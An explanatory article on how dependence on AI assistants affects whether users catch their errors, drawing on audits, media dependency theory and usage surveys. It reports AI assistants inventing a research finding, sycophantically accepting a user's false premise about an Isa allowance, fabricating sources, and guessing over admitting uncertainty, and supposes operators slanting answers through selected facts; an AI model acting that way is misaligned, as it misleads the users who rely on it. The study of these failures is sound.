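# Dependence on AI assistants and the loss of independent checks on their errors

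## What it means to check an AI assistant independently

An AI assistant is a chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, or an AI search summary that answers questions in ordinary language. People now ask these assistants many questions they once took to a search engine, reference work, newspaper or expert. The answers are often right and sometimes wrong, and the companies that run the assistants can change how they answer. Users therefore need a way to check an answer that doesn't rely on the assistant itself. Researchers in psychology, computing and media studies are studying whether people who come to depend on assistants become less willing to look for errors and less able to recognise them.

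### One wrong answer and the chances to catch it

In April 2026 the researcher Sam Illingworth asked Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, to summarise a scientific paper. According to the summary, the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth had written the paper and knew this was false. *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) explains that in the study, two community groups in Manchester and Bristol wrote poems about environmental change, and the researchers analysed the poems but did not measure memory. The summary also gave the wrong publication year.

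Illingworth caught this error through prior knowledge. That is the quickest check, but users usually lack it because they mostly ask about things they don't already know. Illingworth concedes that the error would have been impossible to spot from the summary alone if the paper had been someone else's.

A reader without that knowledge would first have needed some suspicion, which can't establish whether a claim is true but does prompt people to check it. There was little here to arouse suspicion, because the prose was fluent and as confident as an abstract, and a figure as exact as 27% gives the impression that someone has already checked. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, an article on research by the Open Data Institute (ODI), says people follow wrong automated advice either because they overlook the signs of error or because they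 rate the system's judgement above their own.

Anyone who opened the paper would have found the mistake. Illingworth estimates that opening a source and checking a figure takes about two minutes, and reading around it perhaps ten. The reader has to check the actual document, though. Illingworth offers a prompt for requesting the title, link and exact supporting sentence behind each claim, but warns that an assistant can invent both the source and the sentence.

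Asking another person might have helped, depending on who it was. Illingworth's co-author, Kirsten Jack, would have spotted the false finding at once, but a colleague who had read only the same summary would have confirmed it.

The last kind of check is correction after the user has received the answer. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has written about the chatbot Grok misidentifying footage of a fire in Glasgow as an incident in Tel Aviv. An article like that helps only users who happen to read it. A newspaper that prints a correction reaches at least some of the readers it misled, but nobody contacts the users who were given a wrong answer by a chatbot.

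### Why assistants go wrong, and in what ways

An AI assistant runs on a language model, which learns by predicting the next word across an enormous quantity of text. The model learns how summaries of research papers are usually written, including that they tend to contain a percentage. It reliably reproduces facts that appear often in its training text. A fact that appears once or never leaves hardly any pattern to learn, but the model can still produce a sentence in the usual form. Later training can make this worse if developers score the model on right answers and give no credit for "I don't know", because guessing then improves its score. Connecting the model to a search engine helps because it can work from a document, but it can still misread the document.

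AI assistants sometimes state invented or mistaken facts, which the field calls hallucinations. Inventions seem to be getting rarer. Illingworth used to receive references to papers that did not exist and now hardly ever does; the usual fault is now the overclaim, in which the summary of a real source goes further than the source, for instance by turning a correlation into a cause. Illingworth cites a study that compared 4,900 AI summaries with the original scientific texts. One part of the study compared summaries from three models with expert summaries of the same 100 medical articles, and found that the AI summaries were nearly five times more likely to contain broad generalisations.

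A different fault is sycophancy, which means agreeing with whatever the user already thinks. In *Can you trust AI*, a test for the British consumer organisation Which?, Laughlin describes asking ChatGPT how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an Isa, a tax-free savings account. The real allowance is £20,000. ChatGPT missed the mistake and confidently gave advice that could have put a saver in breach of the tax rules. Prior knowledge saved Illingworth, but it can't help in a case like this, because the user already believes the error and the answer reinforces it.

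AI assistants sometimes reject a false premise. In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published a test of six chatbots and four search engines, using 30 questions built on falsehoods that China, Iran and Russia had spread. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot caught the falsehood, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that the chatbots debunked most of the false stories and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

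That test looked at whether outsiders' propaganda gets through, not at deliberate steering by whoever controls the model, such as the company that built it or a government with power over that company. They could make an assistant favour a product, a party or a version of events without any false statements, by choosing which true facts it presents. Checking the cited sources would confirm those facts without revealing the slant. Users who can catch errors may therefore still not notice this kind of influence.

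### Reliance, dependence and the independent check

Reliance is acting on or believing an assistant's answer in a particular case. It differs from trust, which *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) treats as a willingness or intention to rely. For example, a person who distrusts an assistant can still rely on it because the work is due in an hour.

Overreliance means accepting wrong answers. Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, so a user who rejects every answer avoids overreliance but still does not rely on the assistant appropriately.

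Dependence is a lasting state in which a person can reach certain goals, such as understanding events, only or mainly through the assistant. It doesn't always lead to overreliance. Someone who can't read Ukrainian may depend on an assistant for news from Ukraine and still question its answers closely. Overreliance can also occur without dependence, since someone who uses an assistant twice a month may believe everything it says.

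An independent check tests an answer against knowledge or a source whose errors do not come from the assistant. Independence depends on where the errors come from, not on how many sources the user consults or how good they are. An old encyclopaedia contains plenty of mistakes, but it is very unlikely to repeat a figure that the assistant invented. Asking the assistant whether it is sure does not count as an independent check, and neither does reading a web page that somebody produced with the same assistant. It is doubtful whether asking a second assistant counts, since two models may make the same mistakes.

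### The arithmetic of undetected errors

Three quantities decide how many wrong answers a user ends up believing. The error rate, e, is the share of the assistant's answers that are wrong. The checking rate, v, is the probability that the user checks an answer, given that it is wrong. The catch rate, d, is the probability that a check, once made, exposes the wrong answer. A wrong answer comes to light only if the user checks it and the check works, which has probability v × d, and otherwise it slips through. The undetected error rate U, meaning the share of all answers that are wrong and accepted, is therefore

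U = e × (1 − v × d)

The table applies this to 1,000 answers. The inputs are made up to show how the formula behaves.

| Case | e | v | d | Wrong answers | Caught | Accepted | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 40% | 50% | 50 | 10 | 40 | 4% |
| User checks less | 5% | 10% | 50% | 50 | 2.5 | 47.5 | 4.75% |
| User checks less, model improves | 2% | 10% | 50% | 20 | 1 | 19 | 1.9% |

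Compared with the start, the user in the bottom row checks a quarter as often but accepts fewer than half as many falsehoods, so better models can more than make up for less checking. In this example, with v at 10%, the error rate only has to fall from 5% to about 4.2% to return U to its starting value.

But that result depends on how poor the checking was. The checking caught only one wrong answer in five, so giving it up altogether could raise U only from 4% to 5%. Stopping raises U more for people who check well. A careful professional with v and d both at 90% catches 81% of the wrong answers and has a U of 0.95%. If the professional stops checking, U rises to 5%, and the assistant would have to make less than a fifth as many errors to bring it back down to 0.95%.

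The worry about dependence rests on e, v and d changing together, and there are reasons to think they do. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) links e and v directly, arguing that as hallucinations grow rarer, people trust the tools more and become less likely to catch a mistake. Illingworth says much the same from personal experience. The catch rate, d, may fall as well. A quick search exposes an invented reference, but when a summary overclaims, the same search finds a real paper and reassures the user. If models improve mainly by making fewer of the errors that were easy to spot, d falls for the errors that remain, even for a user who checks as often as before. An assistant that links to good sources could have the opposite effect by making checking easier.

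Because U is a rate, it can fall while a person's false beliefs increase. Someone who goes from asking 100 questions with a U of 4% to asking 1,000 with a U of 1.9% goes from four undetected errors to nineteen. U also gives a wrong publication year the same weight as a wrong drug dose, and it excludes correct answers that a suspicious user rejects. v is hard to measure because it covers only wrong answers. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which participants opened at least one listed source 22–28% of the time. That figure gives a rough hint of the size of v, but people may well click more or less often when the answer is false.

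### How often assistants are wrong

For news, the main evidence on e is still *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC. In mid-2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about news and current affairs in 14 languages. Professional journalists rated more than 3,000 answers and found a significant issue in 45% of them. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and 20% of answers had what the EBU calls major accuracy issues, which include invented details and outdated information.

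Radiodays Europe, a radio industry conference, lists the shares of answers with significant issues as 76% for Gemini, 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. The EBU attributes Gemini's result largely to poor sourcing. The assistants declined to answer less than 1% of the time. When testers at Radio France asked who the Pope was, one assistant said it was Francis, who had died weeks earlier.

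AI assistants' answers had improved somewhat since an earlier BBC study. Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust* reports that, in the BBC's own comparison, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%. The EBU and BBC warn against comparing the international results directly with those of the earlier study.

The raters work for organisations with a stake in the results, because the EBU and its partners are campaigning for AI companies to ask permission before using news content and to pay for it. That doesn't make the ratings wrong, but sourcing faults matter more to a broadcaster than to a reader who only wants to know the Pope's name. The results are also from 2025, which is old for this technology. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) was still quoting them in July 2026 in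 its account of the EBU's case to governments.

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is a newer and smaller audit. Its fact checkers and data scientists asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Some questions were simple, and others covered contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation around the sensitive topics. But the chatbots repeatedly gave outdated figures and policies, or presented a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied in all four nations. The ODI, which built a set of test questions about British public services, also reports high levels of inconsistency. If an assistant is wrong one day and right the next, it has some probability of error on that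 question, and a single test can miss the fault.

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, give more current numbers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measures what a model can recall without searching the web, across industries and academic fields where people use these models for work. Its main score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. In the results for the Gemini 4 generation of models listed by Artificial Analysis, the firm behind the test, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest score, 54. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a score of 46. The best accuracy in the firm's April 2026 listings was 57%, so recall has improved quickly.

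Claude Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of the questions wrongly (68 minus 46), and about 10% got no definite right or wrong answer. The benchmark also publishes a "hallucination rate", which differs from e because it counts wrong answers only among the questions the model failed to get right. Here that would be 22 out of 32, or nearly 70%, even though the model got more than two thirds of the whole test right. The 22% figure is also a poor estimate for everyday use, since the questions are hard and the model has no search engine to help it.

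No single figure works for e, partly because it depends on what counts as an error. The EBU's journalists found major inaccuracies in 20% of the answers they checked, significant issues in 45%, and at least one problem, however small, in 81%. The figure also depends on whether errors are counted per response or per item within it. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, a 2026 study of how often models recommend software packages that do not exist, found that GPT-5.4-mini had the worst rate of five models per package named, 5.02%, but the best per response, 2.15%, chiefly because it refused nearly a third of the requests. The lowest per-package rate among the five, 3.63%, was practically the same as that of the best model of 2024.

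The error rate depends most on the questions. *HalluScore* (2026), an Arabic test with questions written to provoke mistakes, reports factual error rates from about 36% for Claude Sonnet to more than 80% for the weakest models. Models made the fewest mistakes on plain factual questions, and all of them made mistakes on questions with a false premise. The e in the formula should be the error rate for the questions a particular person asks, in that person's own words. A saver who asks ChatGPT what the Isa allowance is faces a lower error rate than one who asks how to invest £25,000 of it, because the second question wrongly assumes the allowance is that large.

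## What media dependency theory predicts about AI assistants

What people ask an assistant, and how much the answer matters, depends on what they need it for. The American media scholars Sandra Ball-Rokeach and Melvin DeFleur published a theory about this kind of need in 1976, in a paper called "A Dependency Model of Mass-Media Effects", and revised it for years afterward.

De Fleur and Ball-Rokeach developed media dependency theory to try to settle an argument about how powerful the press and broadcasting are. Experiments and surveys mostly found that media messages changed people very little, while historians concluded that new media had transformed whole societies. In *Theories of Mass Communication* (1982), they argue that the two groups were studying different things. An experiment usually checks whether a particular message has just changed someone, so it misses the effects of relying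 on a medium for years.

### Goals, resources and alternatives

The theory starts with goals that people can't reach on their own. In a village, neighbours can pass on most of the news that matters. In a large industrial society, people need to know about events far outside their own circle, and media organisations control the resources for gathering or creating information, making it usable and distributing it. Anyone who needs those resources to reach a goal depends on the organisations that control them.

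A later edition of *Theories of Mass Communication* (DeFleur and Ball-Rokeach, 1989) sorts the goals into understanding, orientation (working out how to act) and play, each with a personal and a social form. The table lists the book's examples alongside possible uses of an AI assistant.

| Goal | Example from 1989 | Possible use of an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself | Learning about oneself and growing as a person | Talking through why a job feels wrong |
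| Understanding society | Interpreting the world or the community | Asking what an election result means |
| Orientation in one's own actions | Deciding what to buy | Asking how to invest savings |
| Orientation towards other people | Getting hints on handling a difficult situation | Asking how to word a complaint to a landlord |
| Play alone | Relaxing | Chatting for company |
| Play with others | Going to a film with friends | Writing a quiz for a party |

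Dependence on a medium grows with the number of services that only that medium provides, and with how central those services are to people's lives. National sports coverage is less central to a small town than news of economic decisions that affect its residents. Dependence also grows in a war, an economic crisis or a period of rapid change, because people's usual ways of making sense of things stop working. The stronger the dependence, the more likely the medium's messages are to change what people think, feel and do. If people already understand a situation well enough to deal with it without the medium, the medium's messages do little beyond reinforcing existing beliefs.

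Media organisations also depend on others. Broadcasters need licences from governments and money from advertisers, while governments and companies need the media to reach the public. These relationships largely determine what the media publish, and individual readers and viewers have little influence over them. In a 1985 article on why individuals depend on the media, Ball-Rokeach treated personal goals as only one of several causes, along with a person's position in society, the people they talk to, their surroundings and what the media are doing at the time.

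### Applying the theory to an assistant

Suppose a woman learns that her father has a rare heart condition. She asks an assistant to find and explain the treatment guidelines, and then asks what she should raise with the consultant. At two in the morning she tells it that she is frightened. She might once have needed a library, a magazine and a patient friend for the help she now gets from one assistant. Because this help matters a great deal to her and her situation is uncertain and threatening, the theory predicts that she will depend heavily on the assistant. It also predicts that the assistant's answers will change her beliefs and decisions more than they would if she were asking out of curiosity. DeFleur and Ball-Rokeach use a similar example, and expected people with serious illness in the family to respond strongly to health columns, talk shows and dramas.

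The theory fits AI assistants well up to this point, but in 1989 different media suited different goals. Books and films came out too slowly to help in a crisis, and people might turn to the radio for traffic and weather. Each person used their own mix of media, much of which an assistant now covers by itself. In *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link*, Shen, Liu and Yan (2026) distinguish chatbots from many earlier digital platforms because one system provides practical help, information and emotional support.

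Control over information is lopsided too, since the daughter has no say in what the assistant tells her or leaves out. AI companies need large numbers of subscribers, and they need publishers' reporting to answer questions about the news, but a company loses almost nothing if one user leaves. De Fleur and Ball-Rokeach thought the media could narrow the range of interpretations by controlling which information people receive, but couldn't dictate how each person interprets events. An assistant that presented only selected true facts would narrow its users' interpretations in the same way.

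The theory also gives a reason for caution when checking an answer with a friend. People often turn to someone better informed, but DeFleur and Ball-Rokeach point out that this person usually has no direct experience of distant events either and relies on the same media. They expect the media to be most likely to influence a group directly when nobody in it has first-hand knowledge or a settled view. If the daughter's brother has asked the same assistant, he can't give her an independent check.

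Other features of assistants fit the theory badly. Ball-Rokeach and DeFleur had in mind newspapers and broadcasters that sent the same thing to everybody and couldn't reply. Because an assistant can reply, the daughter can object to an answer or ask for the evidence, which may reveal a mistake, though a sycophantic assistant may just agree with her. Assistants' answers also vary from one user to the next, so the theory's account of agenda-setting, in which the media draw a whole public's attention to the same topics, is hard to apply to them. And an assistant often links to the hospital or newspaper behind its answer, so someone who depends on it completely for finding sources can still end up reading them.

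Assistants are also easy to swap for one another, and a ChatGPT user can switch to Claude within a minute. According to *Connecting Media Dependency Theories*, a 2026 review of 30 studies, dependence is low where functional alternatives, meaning other ways to reach the same goal, are readily available, so dependence on any one assistant ought to be weak. But people can also depend on a whole class of media, and someone who moves between three assistants and consults nothing else still depends on assistants.

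The review also describes a 2015 study by Ognyanova and Ball-Rokeach on online news. People who thought online news was comprehensive depended on the internet more, but how credible they thought it was did not predict their dependence. If the same holds for assistants, a person could depend on one because it covers everything, yet still have a reason to check it because they are unsure that it is accurate.

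### Why more influence doesn't mean worse checking

Media dependency theory predicts that people who depend on AI assistants are easier to influence. It doesn't support the conclusion that they can no longer tell when assistants are wrong, and the mechanism it proposes might even help them catch errors.

In DeFleur and Ball-Rokeach's account, a person comes to a programme or article with a goal, or discovers while watching or reading that it serves one. The more intensely the person depends on it, the more attention they pay and the stronger the feelings it arouses. An attentive, emotionally engaged person then processes the information carefully enough to remember it, and is therefore more likely to change a belief or habit.

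The main test cited for the theory is a study by Ball-Rokeach and two colleagues of a television programme designed to change political beliefs and behaviour. The study kept viewing conditions as natural as possible. Highly dependent viewers reported paying close attention and liking the programme and its presenters. High dependence also made changes in beliefs and long-term behaviour more likely. This is decent evidence for one part of the theory, though De Fleur and Ball-Rokeach had already conceded that the theory as a whole is too abstract for a simple test. Critics add that researchers measure dependency in so many ways that their results are hard to compare.

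These stages don't make people worse at noticing mistakes. If an answer gives two different doses for the same drug, the frightened daughter who reads every line is more likely to spot it than a bored reader. Her attention could raise the catch rate, d, and her fear could raise the checking rate, v. The theory is mainly about how much an answer changes a person once they accept it, which the formula for undetected errors leaves out. Strong influence is good for her if the answer is right.

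The conclusion that dependence lets more errors through requires additional premises about v or d. One possible premise is that dependent users put their effort into applying an answer instead of testing it. This is plausible because people under pressure want the matter settled, but it needs its own evidence because a serious threat is also a good reason to get a second opinion.

People might also check less because the assistant displaces other sources. The theory comes closest to supporting the argument here, since it treats a lack of alternatives as part of what makes a person dependent. But checking one claim is much easier than replacing the assistant. The daughter can open the guideline and compare a dose even if she never manages to work through the cardiology literature alone.

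d falls only if people lose the knowledge they need to recognise a mistake, or never gain it because the assistant did the work. The theory does not explain how people lose a skill they have stopped practising. De Fleur and Ball-Rokeach in fact expected the media to enlarge people's stock of beliefs, which would give a user more to compare an answer with. Even if v and d both fall, a fast enough fall in the error rate e would make up for it.

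### What the dependence scales measure

Mazhar, Jing and colleagues (2026) applied media dependency theory to generative AI in *Anthropomorphism, dependency, and trust in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, combining it with a theory of how people weigh privacy risks against benefits. They found that users trusted AI more when it seemed human-like and less when they worried about privacy. Among more dependent users, trust was more strongly associated with how human-like the AI seemed and less strongly associated with privacy worries.

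This finding gives some support to the idea that dependence weakens caution. A human-like manner isn't evidence of accuracy, so trust based on it is a poor guide to when an assistant's answers need checking. But the finding is about privacy worries, and people can worry about who reads their messages while believing every answer they get, so it doesn't show that dependence reduces doubts about accuracy. People also sometimes check sources they trust.

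*Smarter tools, weaker minds?* (Babu and Sebastian, 2026), a master's thesis, comes closer to measuring how often people check AI answers. Babu and Sebastian surveyed 420 people about young people's use of chatbots and found that higher trust was associated with greater reliance and less critical evaluation. However, the survey recorded how people describe their habits, which may differ from what they do when an answer is wrong.

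Other researchers have built questionnaires that treat dependence as a psychological state. On the Generative AI Dependency Scale, people rate 11 statements from 1 to 5. The statements cover preoccupation with AI, negative consequences of using it, and discomfort when it is unavailable. *Adaptation and validation of the generative AI dependency scale* (Alkan, Boduroğlu and Yıgıter, 2026) describes how the scale was developed through six studies with 1,333 people in the United States and Singapore. The developers started with 30 statements that drew on research into internet and smartphone addiction. They dropped tolerance, the need for ever larger amounts, because becoming more efficient with AI is different from needing more of it. Alkan and colleagues then tested a Turkish version on 640 people and found the same three-part structure.

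Shen and colleagues surveyed 395 adult chatbot users in China using a different scale, with eight statements about relying on chatbots for information, emotional support and everyday decisions. Socially anxious people reported more dependence, and more dependent people reported less resilience, meaning the capacity to cope with setbacks. The link from anxiety to lower resilience through dependence was small.

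He, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 64 sources in *Artificial intelligence dependency in college students* and found no agreement on which scale best measures AI dependence, and no established score above which a person counts as dependent. One scale separates practical from relational dependence, while another separates emotional, functional and cognitive dependence from loss of control. A headline that a certain percentage of students are "dependent on AI" therefore has no fixed meaning.

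The scales also depart from Ball-Rokeach and DeFleur's theory, which defines dependence as a relationship between a person's goals and the resources available for reaching them. Statements about preoccupation and discomfort measure feelings instead. A man whose only news source is an assistant may report no discomfort because he has never been without it. A student who panics when ChatGPT is down may have good textbooks to consult. The student would score higher, even though the man has no independent check on the assistant's errors.

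Frequency of use is a poor substitute for either measure. A professional translator might consult an assistant a hundred times a day and still be able to translate every sentence without it. Someone who uses it once a month to read official letters in a language they don't know depends on it for those letters. Surveys cited by He and colleagues found that 99.2% of Chinese college students used generative AI, but only 47.1% reported any degree of reliance on it. Still, use and dependence tend to go together. *Attachment, Anthropomorphism and Usage Frequency in the context of Relational Dependence*, a student thesis that surveyed 149 users of language models, found that weekly users reported less relational dependence than the most frequent users. But this group tendency doesn't show whether a particular heavy user has an alternative to the assistant.

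### Does dependence lower confidence, or low confidence lead to dependence?

Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can do a task successfully. If relying on an assistant weakens this belief, people may stop trusting their own judgement when it conflicts with the assistant's answer. Zhu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Double-Edged Sword of AI Efficiency*, tested part of this idea in a one-time survey of 576 students aged 18 to 25, 469 of them undergraduates. The students rated how much they preferred quick rewards, how effective they found AI, how much they felt AI had reduced their confidence in working independently, and how dependent they were on it. Average dependence was 2.92 on a five-point scale, slightly below the midpoint.

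Students who preferred quick rewards reported more dependence. Zhu and colleagues split that association into a direct part (0.234) and a part that runs through lower confidence (0.28). They resampled the data 5,000 times to see how much the second figure might vary by chance, and got a range of 0.213 to 0.353. Students who found AI effective also reported more dependence, with a direct part of 0.357 and a part through lower confidence of 0.270. The paper describes the part through lower confidence as more pronounced in both cases, but for perceived effectiveness the direct part is larger.

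Some of this association may come from overlap between the questionnaire's statements. One statement about lost confidence is that the student's ability to think independently has declined as they got used to AI. One about dependence is that other people have remarked that the student can't work or think without it. These describe much the same thing, so anyone who agrees with one is likely to agree with the other. The statement about decline also requires students to judge the cause of the change themselves. Zhu and colleagues did check statistically whether their measures were distinct, but their model scored 0.89 on a fit index for which Alkan and colleagues use 0.90 as the minimum acceptable score.

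The order of events is a larger problem. Zhu and colleagues propose that a taste for quick results lowers confidence, which then increases dependence. But because all the measures were taken at one time and are correlated with one another, a model in which dependence comes first and lowers confidence fits the data equally well. The resampling shows that the association is unlikely to be an accident of who answered the survey, but it doesn't show which change came first. A third factor could also produce both. For example, a term of heavy deadlines could make students doubt themselves and use ChatGPT more. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't establish causes.

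Liu (2025), which applied media dependency theory to generative AI, treats confidence as a cause of dependence rather than a result. In Liu's survey, people with higher self-efficacy depended less on AI. The interviews suggested that dependence develops in stages, from accepting the tool, through habit, to psychological dependence. Both causal directions could be right if low confidence makes people dependent and dependence then lowers their confidence further, but a survey taken at one time would not reveal this cycle.

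Research on mood also leaves cause and effect unclear. The Star's *Survey suggests link between chatbot dependency and depression* (2026) reports that among Americans aged 45 to 64, daily AI users had 50% greater odds of at least moderate depression. The survey could not show whether AI use was a symptom or a cause. Lonely or depressed people may turn to a chatbot because it is available at any hour.

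How people use AI assistants also seems to matter. Notebookcheck's *Study links heavy dependence on ChatGPT with increased self-doubt and social isolation* describes a small French study of young adults in which heavy dependence went with self-doubt, but people who used ChatGPT for brainstorming reported gains in confidence and creativity. Zhu and colleagues found that the association between finding AI effective and depending on it was stronger among students who were confident in their ability in the area where they used AI most. Some of those students may depend on AI because they know how to get good work out of it, and if their confidence is justified, they are also well placed to notice its mistakes.

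Researchers would have to follow the same people over time, or randomly assign some of them to use an assistant, to find out which way causation runs. They would also have to show people wrong answers to learn anything about v or d, and these surveys asked only about attitudes and habits. Lower confidence could change the result in either direction. A nurse who no longer trusts her memory of a drug dose may accept the assistant's answer, or she may check the packet.

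## How far people use assistants as sources, and how often they look further

About half of American adults now use AI chatbots. *Americans and AI 2026*, a survey of 5,119 adults by the non-partisan Pew Research Center (2026), put the share at 49% in February. Pew Research Center (2026) repeated the question in June and found 51%. The share was 33% in 2024, when Pew worded the question a little differently. In the February survey, 24% of adults said they used a chatbot every day, and 4% said they used one almost constantly.

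### What people ask about

In February, 42% of adults told Pew they used chatbots to search for information, 20% to get medical advice and 13% to get news. About half of adults never use a chatbot. Among those who do, around six in seven use one to search for information, about four in ten to get medical advice and about a quarter to get news.

More people read AI search summaries than use chatbots. Pew found that 60% of adults read the summaries, 30% don't and 10% aren't sure. At least 11% of adults must read the summaries without using a chatbot. People have to decide to open ChatGPT, but Google often puts a summary above the search results whether or not the user wants one. Some of the 10% who aren't sure have probably read a summary without knowing what it was.

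When Pew asked how chatbots affect how informed people are, 28% of adults said chatbots help and 5% said they hurt. This is weak evidence that chatbots are accurate, because someone who believes a wrong answer will also feel better informed.

Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, report that in a June Pew survey of 3,488 adults, 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. That is well above the 20% who said in February that they got medical advice from chatbots. The gap doesn't show that use grew that fast, because a list of eight reasons helps people remember and covers more uses than a single question about advice.

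How likely someone else is to catch a chatbot's mistake depends on why the person consulted it. Some 22% of adults use chatbots to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis, and 20% to understand lab results. These people already have the diagnosis or results to compare the answer with, and often an appointment where they can raise it. Adults also use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms (25%) and to help decide whether to see a doctor at all (15%). If a chatbot wrongly reassures someone who is deciding whether to see a doctor, that person may never make the appointment at which the doctor would have found the error.

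Kikuchi and colleagues found that 47% of these health users thought the information was extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful, and only 5% not too helpful or not helpful at all.

### News is still a minority use

The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford University, surveys about 2,000 people in each of 48 countries and territories every year. In 2026, 10% of respondents had used a chatbot for news in the past week, up from 7% in 2025. Use doubled in South Korea, to 14%, and in Greece, to 12%, according to the institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026). It didn't grow in the United States, France, Germany or the United Kingdom, and the United Kingdom had the lowest figure, 4%.

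Only 1% call AI their main source of news, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Most people who get news from chatbots also follow it elsewhere. The institute classes 38% of them as "news lovers", people who follow the news often and with great interest, compared with 22% of everyone surveyed. They are more likely than average to read several outlets, so they have more chances to notice when a chatbot's version of a story doesn't match the others.

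Among users, 44% trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. People who trust chatbots may be more likely to start using them, or people may come to trust them through use. There is some evidence for the first explanation. In Pew's full report, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that non-users' main reason for staying away was lack of interest, followed by worries about privacy and accuracy. If doubters tend to stay away, users will be less sceptical than the public as a whole, even if using a chatbot changes nobody's mind. More than half of users get news from chatbots without saying that they trust it.

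Among people who use chatbots for news, 42% ask follow-up questions, the most common use, and 33% ask the chatbot to judge how reliable a news source is. This use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is limited, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. It can be a check on a newspaper, because most of the newspaper's mistakes don't come from the chatbot, but it doesn't check the chatbot itself. A reader who lets a chatbot decide which newspapers to believe also gives it some control over the sources that might later contradict it.

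### Who clicks through to the source

In the Reuters Institute's report, 4% of all people surveyed across 27 markets said they always or often click through from a chatbot's answer to the original news source. This figure has been widely repeated in a misleading form. PPC Land, a marketing news site, described it as a share of chatbot users, which would mean that 96% of people who get news from chatbots seldom look at where it came from. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* invites the same misreading by placing the figure beside the 44% of active users who trust AI news.

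The 4% is a share of everyone the institute surveyed in those markets, and only 9% of them use chatbots for news. Amy Ross Arguedas, a co-author of the report, explains in the Reuters Institute podcast *Digital News Report 2026. Episode 4* (2026) that the 4% figure is low largely because so few people use chatbots for news. Among those who do, 42% say they always or often click through.

| Where people start | Always or often click through, share of everyone surveyed | Always or often click through, share of those who use it for news |
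|---|---|---|
| AI chatbots | 4% | 42% |
| Search engines | 19% | 44% |
| Social media | 17% | 36% |

The two columns are consistent, since 42% of 9% is just under 4%. South Korea had the highest figure for the whole population, 8%. Although 56% of users there say they click through, only 14% of people use chatbots for news.

People who get news from a chatbot report looking at the source about as often as people who get it from a search engine. The institute advises caution about this comparison because the groups are so different. Nearly everybody uses search engines, including people with little interest in the news, while chatbots attract enthusiasts who might click through often whichever tool they used.

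People who click through from chatbots also have somewhat different reasons for doing so. Wanting more detail is the most common reason on every platform, but 51% of those who click through from chatbots give it, compared with 59% for search and 60% for social media. Chatbot users are more likely than the other groups to say that they want to verify the news or find out about the source. The differences are small, 9 percentage points at most, but they suggest that at least some users think a chatbot's answer needs checking. People who click because they doubt an answer should also find more errors than people who are just curious, provided that they tend to doubt the answers that are wrong, but a confident, fluent mistake like the one Illingworth received gives them little reason for doubt.

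### What browsing records show

All these click-through figures are self-reported, and the Reuters Institute points out that people may misremember or give the answer that sounds responsible. Browsing records avoid both problems, but they don't show why somebody clicked.

In March 2025, 900 American adults let the Pew Research Center record the web pages they visited. They made 68,879 different Google searches. The researchers repeated the searches in April to see which produced an AI Overview, Google's name for its summary, and 18% did. Pew's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) gave the first results, and *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed them further.

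People clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of these visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

However, the searches that bring up a summary are not typical. In Pew's data, 60% of searches beginning with a word like "who" or "why" produced one, but only 8% of searches of one or two words did. Someone who types "who wrote Middlemarch" needs a name and has no reason to click. Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and form of each search and for each person's habits, and the differences remained. But they couldn't adjust for everything a person might have wanted from the search, and they don't claim that the summaries caused them. They also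 reran the searches weeks later, which may have put some pages in the wrong group, because Google doesn't always show a summary for the same search.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested cause and effect with an experiment. In January and February 2026, 1,065 Americans installed a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 chosen at random, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual. The rest were sent to Google's conversational AI Mode, but so many dropped out or got around it that Agarwal and Sen treat those results as exploratory.

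On searches that would normally bring up a summary, people who saw it clicked on 0.38 outside links per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose summaries the extension had hidden. They clicked on no outside link in 72% of searches, compared with 54% for the other group. The two groups behaved alike on searches that produced no summary, as expected if the summaries caused the difference. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen put the fall in clicks at 39.8% and reported that links inside the summaries drew only about 8% of all clicks.

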